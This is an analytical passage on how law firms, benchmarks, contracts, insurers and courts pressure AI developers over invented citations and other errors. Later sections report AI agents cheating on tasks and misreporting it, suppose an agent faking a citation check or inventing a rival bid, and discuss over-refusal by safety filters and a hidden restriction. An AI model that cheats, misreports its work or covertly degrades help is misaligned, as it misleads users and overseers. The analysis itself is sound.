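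A legal benchmark has since begun to penalize invented facts, a step in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of LAB. At launch in July 2026, a model could pass a task by meeting every criterion even if its document contained invented facts. Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2% of tasks passed, while 13 of the 28 models passed none, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Harvey then found in studies with legal professionals that hallucinations strongly affected which documents they preferred. In the new version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a task scores zero if the document contains a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

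The table sets the new results beside those from Vals AI, whose scoring depends on the criteria alone.

| Model | Criteria met (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task (Artificial Analysis) | Tasks passed, with hallucination check (Artificial Analysis) | Tasks passed, no such check (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% | 23.3% |
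| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | 5.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely hallucinates, scores about the same in both tests. Models from Meta, Alibaba and SpaceXAI score much lower in the test that checks for hallucinations. The check probably explains some of the difference, although Claude Fable 5.2 scores slightly better with it than without it. Vals AI also warns against comparing its results with Artificial Analysis's because the two use different software and judges.

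A model can also meet most of a test's criteria and still hallucinate often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in Artificial Analysis's top 15, but produced 1.68 material hallucinations per task. GPT-6.2 Astra, at a lower effort setting, met 90.5% and produced 0.03 per task. Over 120 tasks, that is about 200 material hallucinations for Muse Spark and about four for Astra.

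The new rule penalises invented padding, but it still does not reward a model for flagging a fact it lacks. If a criterion requires that fact, the model scores zero for the task whether it omits the fact or guesses wrong, but a lucky guess may pass. To favour flagging the gap over guessing, the test would need negative scores for wrong guesses or criteria that give credit for flagging. Buyers can also check the hallucination counts, which Artificial Analysis publishes separately.

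Lawyers' preferences therefore changed a test, but the new test is less likely to have made OpenAI's models more careful. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, already produced only 0.03 material hallucinations per task. The new version of the test uses Grok 4.7, also released in September, as one of its judges, so OpenAI had probably finished most of GPT-6 Astra's training before the new scoring existed. OpenAI may have made its models more careful because of an argument its own researchers made in 2025, or because of complaints from customers in many industries.

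### Missing results and practised tests

Buyers often see only the results that vendors are willing to release. Harvey and Thomson Reuters took part in the first Vals report but are not in the October one. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the October test and then didn't want its results made public.

Selective publication can make a whole market look more accurate than it is. Suppose ten products would each answer 75% of all possible questions correctly, and each takes a 200-question test. Luck will typically move a score about three percentage points up or down. If only the top five publish their scores, those scores will average about 77%, even though all ten products are equally accurate.

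Some vendors also write the tests used to evaluate their own products. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), by a Thomson Reuters executive, describes how experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal on 50 tasks from its own benchmark. The company knows its customers' work well, but it also chooses the tasks on which its product is judged. Harvey has a similar conflict of interest, though it was willing to publish GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.5% result when it announced that the model was available to its customers.

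A lab or vendor can also raise its score by tuning its system on similar questions. Magesh and colleagues point out that anyone who tests a closed product has to send it the questions, and that fixing the errors they found would not prove that the general problem was solved.

The choice of questions can exaggerate progress even if no developer trains for the test. For its BigLaw Bench research set, Harvey worked with the data company Snorkel AI to find case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search, according to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*. Such questions are useful for exposing weaknesses, but some models will have failed by chance, so the next models should score higher even if they are no better overall.

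### Where the improvement came from

The best evidence that lawyers' tests can improve a model comes from Tenet, which Harvey made by training Kimi K3 on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as LAB's. Harvey rewarded the model for the share of criteria it met and the number of legal problems it solved, with a bonus for a perfect document. Tenet then completed almost twice as many unseen LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points.

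Tenet also did substantially better than Kimi K3 on legal tests it had not seen in training, made by two other companies, Mercor and Crosby. This suggests that Harvey did more than teach the model how Harvey grades answers, although Mercor is not fully independent, since it helped Harvey build the training data. On the hardest questions in a test by Scale AI, Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 scored 36.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

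Scores can also rise substantially without any change to the model. In *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project, new instructions and software around a model raised the share of LAB criteria it met from 40.3% to 69.1%, with no further training. Harvey found that running Kimi K3 in Harvey's own software raised a Mercor score from 58.8% to 67.5%. A law firm may well get better answers because its vendor improved the software around the same model.

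Answers from Lexis+ AI changed while Magesh and colleagues were studying it in 2024. The researchers could not tell whether LexisNexis had improved its software or a lab had improved the underlying model.

General progress probably explains most of the rise in BigLaw Bench scores, since several labs' models improved at about the same time. Sacra, an investor research company, counts xAI's models among those that overtook Harvey's custom model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the company's newest generation of models to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It lists professional work as one of several strengths, including software engineering, cybersecurity and science.

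Differences between labs also suggest that a lab's research choices can affect accuracy more than who its customers are. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and its leaders say those businesses want fewer hallucinations. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 produced about 12 times as many material hallucinations per task as GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence is limited because it comes from one test of one kind of work, and OpenAI also has many business customers.

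Rivalry for law firms has changed what the labs sell. Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in May 2026, and OpenAI followed in September with Astra for Law (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) describes a product for both law firms and legal software companies. The rivalry is partly a result of demand, since the labs would have little reason to compete for these customers if legal work did not bring in money.

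Astra for Law now leads Artificial Analysis's version of LAB with 20.8%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is about seven tasks out of 120 and could be partly luck. Astra for Law also has a built-in legal search index, so its lead does not show that OpenAI trained the model differently for lawyers.

### Separating demand from general progress

A lab could run a controlled experiment by post-training two copies of one pretrained model with equal computing power. It would train the first copy on lawyers' tasks, with penalties for false citations, and the second on an equal number of other tasks. Graders would then mark both copies' answers to new legal questions without knowing which copy wrote each answer, and neither copy would have a search tool. Harvey's work on Tenet comes close to this design, but it compared the trained model with the original rather than with a copy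 trained on other tasks.

This experiment would show whether buyers' tests can make a model more accurate. To estimate whether they have done so, researchers could compare models' error rates in law with those in a field that is equally hard for models but has few paying customers, such as medieval history. If error rates fell further in law, the difference would roughly measure the combined effect of commercial demand and anything else peculiar to legal work.

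The researchers would again need new questions, since a lab may have trained on published ones. They would also need the lab's records of why it chose its training tasks, because they could not tell from error rates alone whether the lab was responding to a law firm's request or a rival's score.

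## Can buyers make a developer pay for errors?

The simplest way for a customer to punish a lab is to stop buying, and many of Anthropic's customers can do that almost at once. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that much of its revenue comes from customers without long-term commitments, whose contracts let them use less or leave with limited or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

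### Income that can leave overnight

Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $26.3 billion (79%) was consumption-based, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. A customer on such terms can cut its payments by using Claude less, without cancelling.

Anthropic's own bills are far less flexible. On 2 November it amended the filing to show about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. Third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the amount due. Customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue.

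This gives customers as a group a lot of leverage. If they had spent 10% less in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost $1.7 billion of revenue and, with costs unchanged, its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to about $2.3 billion. Some costs would eventually have fallen, since Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter on short-term computing that it could let lapse. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, enough to survive a bad year.

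Growth has also made the loss of individual customers easy to overlook. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, more than the roughly $3.6 billion that its five largest customers together spent in the third. A lab growing at that rate can lose many unhappy customers and still report a record quarter. But growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and if it keeps slowing, each lost customer will matter more.

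Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk of customers leaving. Kahn reports that it offers cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises customers to resist long contracts. A law firm that signs one gets a discount but gives up the right to cancel, which is its main way to punish the lab if the next model is worse.

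### Who has the leverage

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its nine-month revenue, or $8.3 billion, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). That averages roughly $1.7 billion each. No single customer exceeded 10% of revenue, whereas two unnamed customers each supplied 12% in 2025.

A law firm that pays Anthropic $2 million a year would be among the 1,900 or so customers that spend more than $1 million, but it would provide only about 0.003% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The average top-five customer spends as much as around 1,100 such firms. If 100 of these firms left in protest at invented citations, Anthropic would lose about 0.3% of its revenue.

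Anthropic's best-known large customers make coding tools. *Did Anthropic Just Lose Its Biggest Customer?* (Schmalbach, 2026) quotes Aman Sanger, co-founder of the coding company Cursor, as saying in January 2025 that "we are without a doubt their largest customer." An older VentureBeat analysis said that Anthropic depended on its coding partnerships with Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, and that both could switch providers relatively easily. Anthropic has not published a comparable figure for legal work, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much less lawyers matter to it as customers.

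The difference affects which errors a lab has most reason to fix. A coding company loses money when a program fails its tests or an agent reports that it has finished when it hasn't. Fixing these errors also helps lawyers somewhat, because a model that reports an unfinished program may also report an unsuccessful search. Lawyers gain less from a model's better grasp of programming languages. A lab that sets its priorities by revenue will probably be late to fix errors about the law of hearsay.

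An application vendor has more leverage than a single law firm because it pools many firms' spending, which is how Harvey could insist on zero data retention from every lab it uses. Cloud platforms help buyers less. They handled 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026, and a firm that buys there can move to another lab's model without changing supplier. That makes leaving easier, but Anthropic will mostly see a drop in volume without learning why the firm left.

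### Why customers have actually switched

Companies move between labs quickly. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks what its customers buy. In early December 2025, 60% of the money that first-time buyers spent with OpenAI and Anthropic went to OpenAI. By March, Anthropic was receiving over 73% of all first-time spending on AI tools, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote in a post quoted by CIO Dive that the pace of development "overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness."

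Some of the spending has since moved the other way. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work at Rippling, which makes human resources software, and OpenAI's did 16%. By October, OpenAI's share had risen to 52% and Anthropic's had fallen to 18%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. Rippling wanted to cut costs and found OpenAI cheaper, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises the same report.

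Replit, a coding app, had planned to stay with Anthropic. But Anthropic would not renew a discount unless Replit promised to spend more, and OpenAI offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit moved most of its AI spending. The change took hours of work on its code and a few days for its products, less time than Replit had spent negotiating its previous contract with Anthropic. Lindy, a startup that sells AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to the cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek, which its chief executive said would save millions of dollars (Quartz, 2026).

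Money was the reported reason in all three cases. This worry is common. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. One consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

Labs respond to the complaints that make customers leave. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A lab under pressure to lower prices may cut back on the extra computation that lets a model check its answers, so customers leaving over price could make models less accurate.

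Law firms have less reason than Replit to look for cheaper tokens. Suppose a more careful model adds $3 to the cost of a memo and saves a lawyer ten minutes of checking, worth $50 at $300 an hour. A firm that did this calculation would pay for accuracy and switch to get it. But a firm that subscribes to a vendor's product doesn't choose the model or see the token bill. The vendor does both, and if it chooses the less careful model, it saves the $3 while the firm bears the cost of the extra checking. The vendor still has to consider the lawyers' time because it fears losing them as customers.

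Firms that buy directly are also slower to switch models than coding startups. Legal Geek's *AI game plans* warns that switching is not straightforward in regulated fields such as law. A firm has to repeat its security review, check what it has promised clients about their data, and retest its instructions on the new model. Using several models at once reduces this work, because the firm or its vendor has already done it for each model. It also makes partial exit possible. A vendor can move contract review to one lab and leave litigation research with another, which gives both labs slightly more information than a cancelled account would.

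### Spellbook leaves for another competitor

The clearest report of a legal company punishing a lab concerns Spellbook, a startup whose software reviews and drafts contracts. Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to Sacra's summary of a November Forbes report. Nothing in that summary suggests that Claude had been making more mistakes. Spellbook was paying a supplier that had become a rival, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) describes this as a general threat to companies that build on Anthropic's models.

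OpenAI sells Astra for Law directly to law firms as well as to vendors, so a vendor that switches to OpenAI is still buying from a competitor. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names Harvey and Legora among the vendors that can build on it. Microsoft followed in October, and Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026) counts it as the fourth large AI company in five months to build products for lawyers. A vendor that refuses to buy from any competitor now has few frontier developers to choose from. It could train an open-weight model, as Harvey did with Tenet, if it has the staff and the money.

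Spellbook's move still shows that a legal vendor can move its spending away from a lab within months of a grievance. Vendors could do the same over false citations, but only if the error rate were high enough to lose them customers and a rival model were clearly better. The differences in hallucination between models on Harvey's benchmark suggest that a clearly better rival sometimes exists.

### What the contracts promise

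Standard contract terms give a buyer that stays little basis for recovering its losses. Anthropic's commercial terms from mid-2025 disclaim any warranty that Claude's output is accurate or free of error. OpenAI's services agreement from the same year makes the customer responsible for evaluating output, including by human review where appropriate. Labs revise these documents often, and large customers negotiate their own versions, usually in private.

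Both sets of terms also cap the lab's liability at roughly what the customer paid in the preceding 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Google's cloud terms have a similar cap. For the firm that pays $2 million a year, an error that cost a client $20 million would leave at least $18 million uncovered.

The disclaimer matters more than the cap on damages, because a lab that never promised accuracy has not broken its contract when its model invents a case. The size of the cap would matter only if the firm found some other failure, such as a breach of confidentiality.

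Service-level agreements don't usually compensate buyers for a model's wrong answers either. They promise credits against future bills if the supplier misses a performance target, and for AI models the target is generally about whether the service is running. Google's cloud agreements, for example, count errors by the number of requests that its servers fail to process, so a response containing an invented court judgment doesn't count as an error.

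Audit rights are similarly narrow. Business customers can usually get an outside auditor's report on a lab's security, and data protection terms may let them check how it handles personal information. A law firm couldn't learn from either how often the model misstates the law or what the lab did about it. European banks are in a stronger position. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The Act is mainly about keeping systems running and secure, but it shows that regulators can get buyers a term few would win by bargaining alone, by making it compulsory.

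### The one kind of error labs agreed to pay for

Labs do accept liability for copyright infringement. If a publisher sues a business customer because a model's output copied the publisher's text, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will each defend the customer and pay the damages, subject to conditions. For instance, the customer must not have intended to infringe or switched off the lab's filters.

Microsoft announced such an indemnity in September 2023, followed by Google in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Business customers had been worried about lawsuits over training data, and a supplier without an indemnity would have looked riskier than one that had it. No law required these indemnities. Their spread is probably the best example of the race to the top that Dario Amodei describes, although it concerns who pays for a mistake rather than how to prevent one.

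The same thing hasn't happened with accuracy because false statements are common, and the harm they do depends on whether the customer checks. Copyright claims are rare and mostly arise from choices that only the lab could make, such as what to train on. Suppose the law firm that pays $2 million a year asks 200,000 questions in that time, and one answer in 20,000 contains an error that its lawyers miss and that costs $100,000. The ten errors would cost $1 million, half of what the lab earns from the firm. If the lab agreed to pay and the lawyers then checked less carefully and missed twice as many errors, the lab would lose the entire fee.

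Moral hazard is economists' term for the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. It gives a lab good reason to refuse unlimited liability, but weaker reason to refuse all liability, since insurers manage the same problem by making policyholders pay the first part of any loss.

### Insurers begin to ask questions

If neither the lab nor the vendor will pay, a firm may turn to its insurer, but insurers have started to limit what they cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies don't normally cover bad professional advice. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and drafted a broad exclusion for claims arising from AI, which can also be added to professional liability policies.

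English solicitors have more protection because they must carry insurance that meets minimum terms their regulator sets. Those terms leave insurers little room to refuse a client's claim because a lawyer used AI. Insurers can still raise the premium or ask, before renewal, which AI tools the firm uses and who checks the output.

Insurers could put pressure on labs in a way that a single firm cannot. An insurer that covers 500 law firms would see claims from all of them. If firms that used one model had twice as many claims over false citations, the insurer could charge them more. A $20,000 difference in the annual premium would give each firm a reason to prefer the better model without running any tests.

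A few companies are trying to build a market for insurance against AI errors. In 2025, Armilla began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI system performs markedly worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, has written a standard for AI agents that includes tests for hallucination, and it links certification to insurance. Underwriters Laboratories is a precedent. American fire insurers supported it in the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment was burning down the buildings they covered. Manufacturers came to want its certification mark because buyers and insurers asked for it.

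For now, most of the pressure reaches the law firm but not the developer. Insurers have few claims to learn from, and they can most easily demand better supervision, which the firm controls. They also usually insure a product as the customer uses it, with search tools and human reviewers, so they may learn little about the underlying model from a claim.

Labs need insurance as well. According to Sacra, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance coverage. An insurer could in principle require better testing as a condition of coverage. It would have the most influence over losses small enough to insure, and much less over a disaster that would bankrupt both the insurer and the lab.

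### Where liability stops

A judge who sanctions a lawyer for citing a case that AI invented usually does not penalize the developer, because the developer is not a party to the lawsuit. The lawyer's firm could pay the penalty and then sue its AI supplier, but it would have to explain why it relied on output that the supplier had told it to verify.

Businesses that use chatbots to serve their own customers can also be held liable for the chatbots' errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot misdescribed the refund rules for bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed. The passenger did not have to identify the chatbot's developer to recover the money from the airline.

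The leading American case against a lab itself is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT first warned that it could not open the link to it, then wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun rights group. The real complaint did not mention Walters. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court.

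In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and Riehl's own knowledge of the case.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about those that remained, and Walters offered no evidence of a standard of care that it had failed to meet.
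- Walters had suffered no harm that the law could compensate.

A law firm would find the first ground especially discouraging. Its lawyers have read the same warnings and have a professional duty to check the output, so a court could easily decide that they should not have believed it either. The second ground leaves more room for change, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would do. A plaintiff who could show that rival labs had adopted a cheap, effective safeguard would have a stronger case than Walters did, so progress by one lab could raise the legal risk for the others. The ruling comes from a single state trial court, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it.

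Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI-written search summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company said customers had cancelled contracts as a result. If that is true, it suffered the kind of measurable loss that Walters could not prove.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026, concerns legal work done with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, a woman who had settled a disability benefits dispute with Nippon Life, an insurer, asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice. She then dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case and file dozens of further documents, at least one of which cited a case that did not exist. Nippon Life accused OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence.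 It sought about $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

Nippon Life was not the user and had never accepted OpenAI's terms, so OpenAI could not rely on an agreed disclaimer or liability cap. A ruling in Nippon Life's favour would let those harmed by bad legal output recover damages from a lab even where customers cannot. But the theory has serious difficulties. The woman decided what to file, and the court could have sanctioned her for it. A judge might also doubt that software practises law when it answers a question, since a similar rule could cover ordinary legal reference books. And if Nippon Life won, the cheapest response for OpenAI might be to have ChatGPT decline legal questions from the public, which would reduce false output without making the model more accurate.

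### What would move the cost

The most realistic contract change is a narrow promise by the vendor that every case its product cites exists in a named database and contains any words the product quotes from it. If a citation failed that test, the vendor would pay for the corrected filing and any costs order, up to several times the annual fee. The parties could settle a dispute in minutes by checking the database. The vendor could keep the promise at little expense by running the same check automatically before the lawyer saw the answer.

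Such a term would cover only the crudest errors, not a real case cited for the wrong point, because lawyers can argue about that indefinitely. It might also never affect the lab, since a vendor would probably meet the promise by adding a citation checker and leaving the model unchanged. To pass the cost on to the lab, the vendor would need a matching promise from the lab about something the model does by itself, such as quoting accurately from a document it has been given. A buyer of Harvey's size could plausibly ask for that. A single law firm could not, but a vendor would find it harder to refuse several dozen firms that adopted one standard clause.

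Courts could make developers pay more for errors even if the parties don't agree to new terms. In England, a judge can refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap in a supplier's standard terms, although many of the labs' contracts fall under another country's law. An American court could find a lab negligent because it knew about a particular fault, had a fix and released the model anyway. A plaintiff making that claim would want evidence like the release records OpenAI published after its problems with sycophancy.

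From 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI, as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim, not businesses, and only for harm such as injury, damage to personal property or loss of data. A law firm that loses a client over a false citation has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover.

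Regulators have had more success with companies that advertised accuracy. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patient records and claimed a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The attorney general's office had concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. The Federal Trade Commission obtained $193,000 from DoNotPay, which had promoted itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. Both companies were application vendors, but the same consumer protection laws apply to labs. A disclaimer in a contract is a poor defence against a charge of false advertising, so labs have good reason to measure an error rate carefully before publishing it, or not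 to publish one.

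## Do buyers ask for safety, or only for what protects them?

A law firm has limited bargaining power with an AI supplier, so it has to choose what to ask for. It could ask for fewer invented cases, a lower bill or stricter handling of client files. It could also ask how the supplier stops other people from using the model to make weapons, but there is little sign that buyers ask this.

### What buyers say they want

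Investors in the labs publish much of the survey evidence. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. It found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when choosing a model. One executive said that price mattered more because all the models now did most tasks well enough.

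Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Asked why they changed models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. With 600 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the order means little. A bigger problem is that Menlo combined security and safety in a single answer, so a bank worried about leaking account numbers would have chosen the same answer as one worried about engineered pandemics. Nearly all who chose it were presumably thinking of leaks.

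In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, about three-quarters of the lawyers surveyed named accuracy as a concern about AI, and nearly half named privacy and security. But lawyers who worry about accuracy may still buy a less accurate product if it is cheaper.

In its survey on AI costs, Bain asked companies about the results of their spending rather than why they chose a model, and concluded that "the value didn't arrive." Axios reported in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern over cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

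These surveys support only a rough ranking. For lawyers, accuracy probably comes first and security second, because of their duty of confidentiality. Price seems to matter most to software companies that use huge numbers of tokens, such as Replit and Rippling. Capability is hard to rank separately from accuracy, since a more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes. Catastrophic-risk safety can't be ranked because none of the surveys reported it as a separate reason. Buyers may still care about it, but the people who study this market evidently don't expect it to decide a sale.

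The labs' own sales efforts are further evidence of this. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it cut the price of having Claude refer back to already processed material by 75% and introduced new safeguards for business customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the standard way to launch a model, because greater intelligence was no longer enough without answers to customers' concerns about cost and data handling.

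### When a model cheats its user

The interests of buyers and the public overlap most when a model deceives its user. Suppose a law firm asks an AI agent to check 200 citations against a database, and the database stops responding after the first 50. If the agent marks all 200 as verified, the firm would file a brief with 150 unchecked citations. Such deception alarms people who fear losing control of AI, because a model that fakes a citation check might also cheat on a safety test.

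In early December, the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of how often agents cheat. Across 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The rates should be lower in ordinary legal work, which probably offers fewer temptations to cheat than a test designed to detect cheating.

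Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have also measured cheating in tests of models' hacking skills. They count a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A second AI model reads the whole record of the first model's reasoning and actions and flags violations. The researchers compared its verdicts with cases of cheating that people had identified, but it may still miss some, so they treat their results as a minimum.

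The UK tested five frontier AI models for cheating, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about it afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, so a law firm can't find out whether an agent cheated just by asking it.

Gray Swan's cheating rates are only days old, so nobody can yet tell whether buyers will act on them. Buyers would find it hard to guess a model's rate from the lab's name, since two of Google's models are at 8.0% and 62.8%. Legal benchmarks don't help much either. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 produce almost the same number of material hallucinations per task in Artificial Analysis's legal test, but Grok cheated about 12 times as often as Claude in Gray Swan's test.

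Price could also lead buyers to choose less honest models. Google sells its Flash models as the faster, cheaper option, and several companies that recently switched labs did so to save money. A good test would compare spending on two models with similar prices and capabilities but very different cheating rates. If businesses cared about the difference, spending should shift toward the more honest model in the months after the rates were published. Cloud platforms and Ramp, the spending-management company, already hold data that could show such a shift.

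Buyers' interests stop overlapping with safety when a model deceives someone else on their behalf. An agent negotiating with a supplier might invent a rival bid and get a 10% discount. The buyer would save money and have no reason to complain, even if it found out. But anyone worried about controlling AI would find this nearly as troubling as a model that lies to its user.

### The demand for fewer refusals

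Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a defence lawyer might ask how the explosive device described in an indictment was supposed to work, and get no answer because a bomb-maker could ask the same thing. Customers benefit from less over-refusal, and so does the public, as long as the lab can reduce it without also helping bomb-makers.

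Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, had a milder version of the problem. If a request touched on certain dangerous topics, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

A filter like this makes most of its mistakes on harmless requests, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose 10 in every million requests come from someone trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests, or more than 1,000 for each attacker it stops. Customers may complain about any of those interruptions, but nobody will complain about the attacker the filter missed.

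In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People asking about symptoms or lab results were among those who benefited. In the example, a cut of that size would reduce the interruptions from 10,000 to about 1,500. Everyone gained if Anthropic achieved this by making the filter better at telling students from attackers. But customers would be just as pleased if Anthropic had simply made the filter more lenient, in which case it might now catch seven attackers instead of nine. The 85% figure doesn't show which change Anthropic made. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce these mistakes quickly, so complaints may have affected only the timing.

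Customers reacted much more angrily to a restriction they couldn't see. When someone used Fable 5 to develop frontier AI, for instance by building a pretraining system, Anthropic planned to quietly make Claude less helpful by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model itself. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) objected on behalf of small software companies. Ready runs a travel app and trains some of its AI components. If Claude gave bad advice about one of them, Ready couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was impossible or the hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic had estimated that the restriction affected only 0.03% of developers.

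Anthropic backed down a day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told *WIRED*, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced. It promised to make the restriction visible. Willison welcomed that but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

The critics had identified a real defect, since a tool that secretly does worse work endangers anyone who relies on it. They succeeded, but the restriction stayed in place. It is harder to say what the public gained or lost, because the rule both protected Anthropic from competitors and discouraged others from building powerful AI.

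The dispute over keeping customers' data for 30 days was a more direct conflict between catching attackers and protecting clients' secrets. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the 30-day period also matched a White House executive order, which set up a voluntary scheme for labs to share frontier models with the government before release. This gave buyers another reason to wonder who might eventually see their files.

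### A customer that wanted looser limits

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude, a request most businesses would never make. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the later court opinion.

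Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk." Three days later, the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

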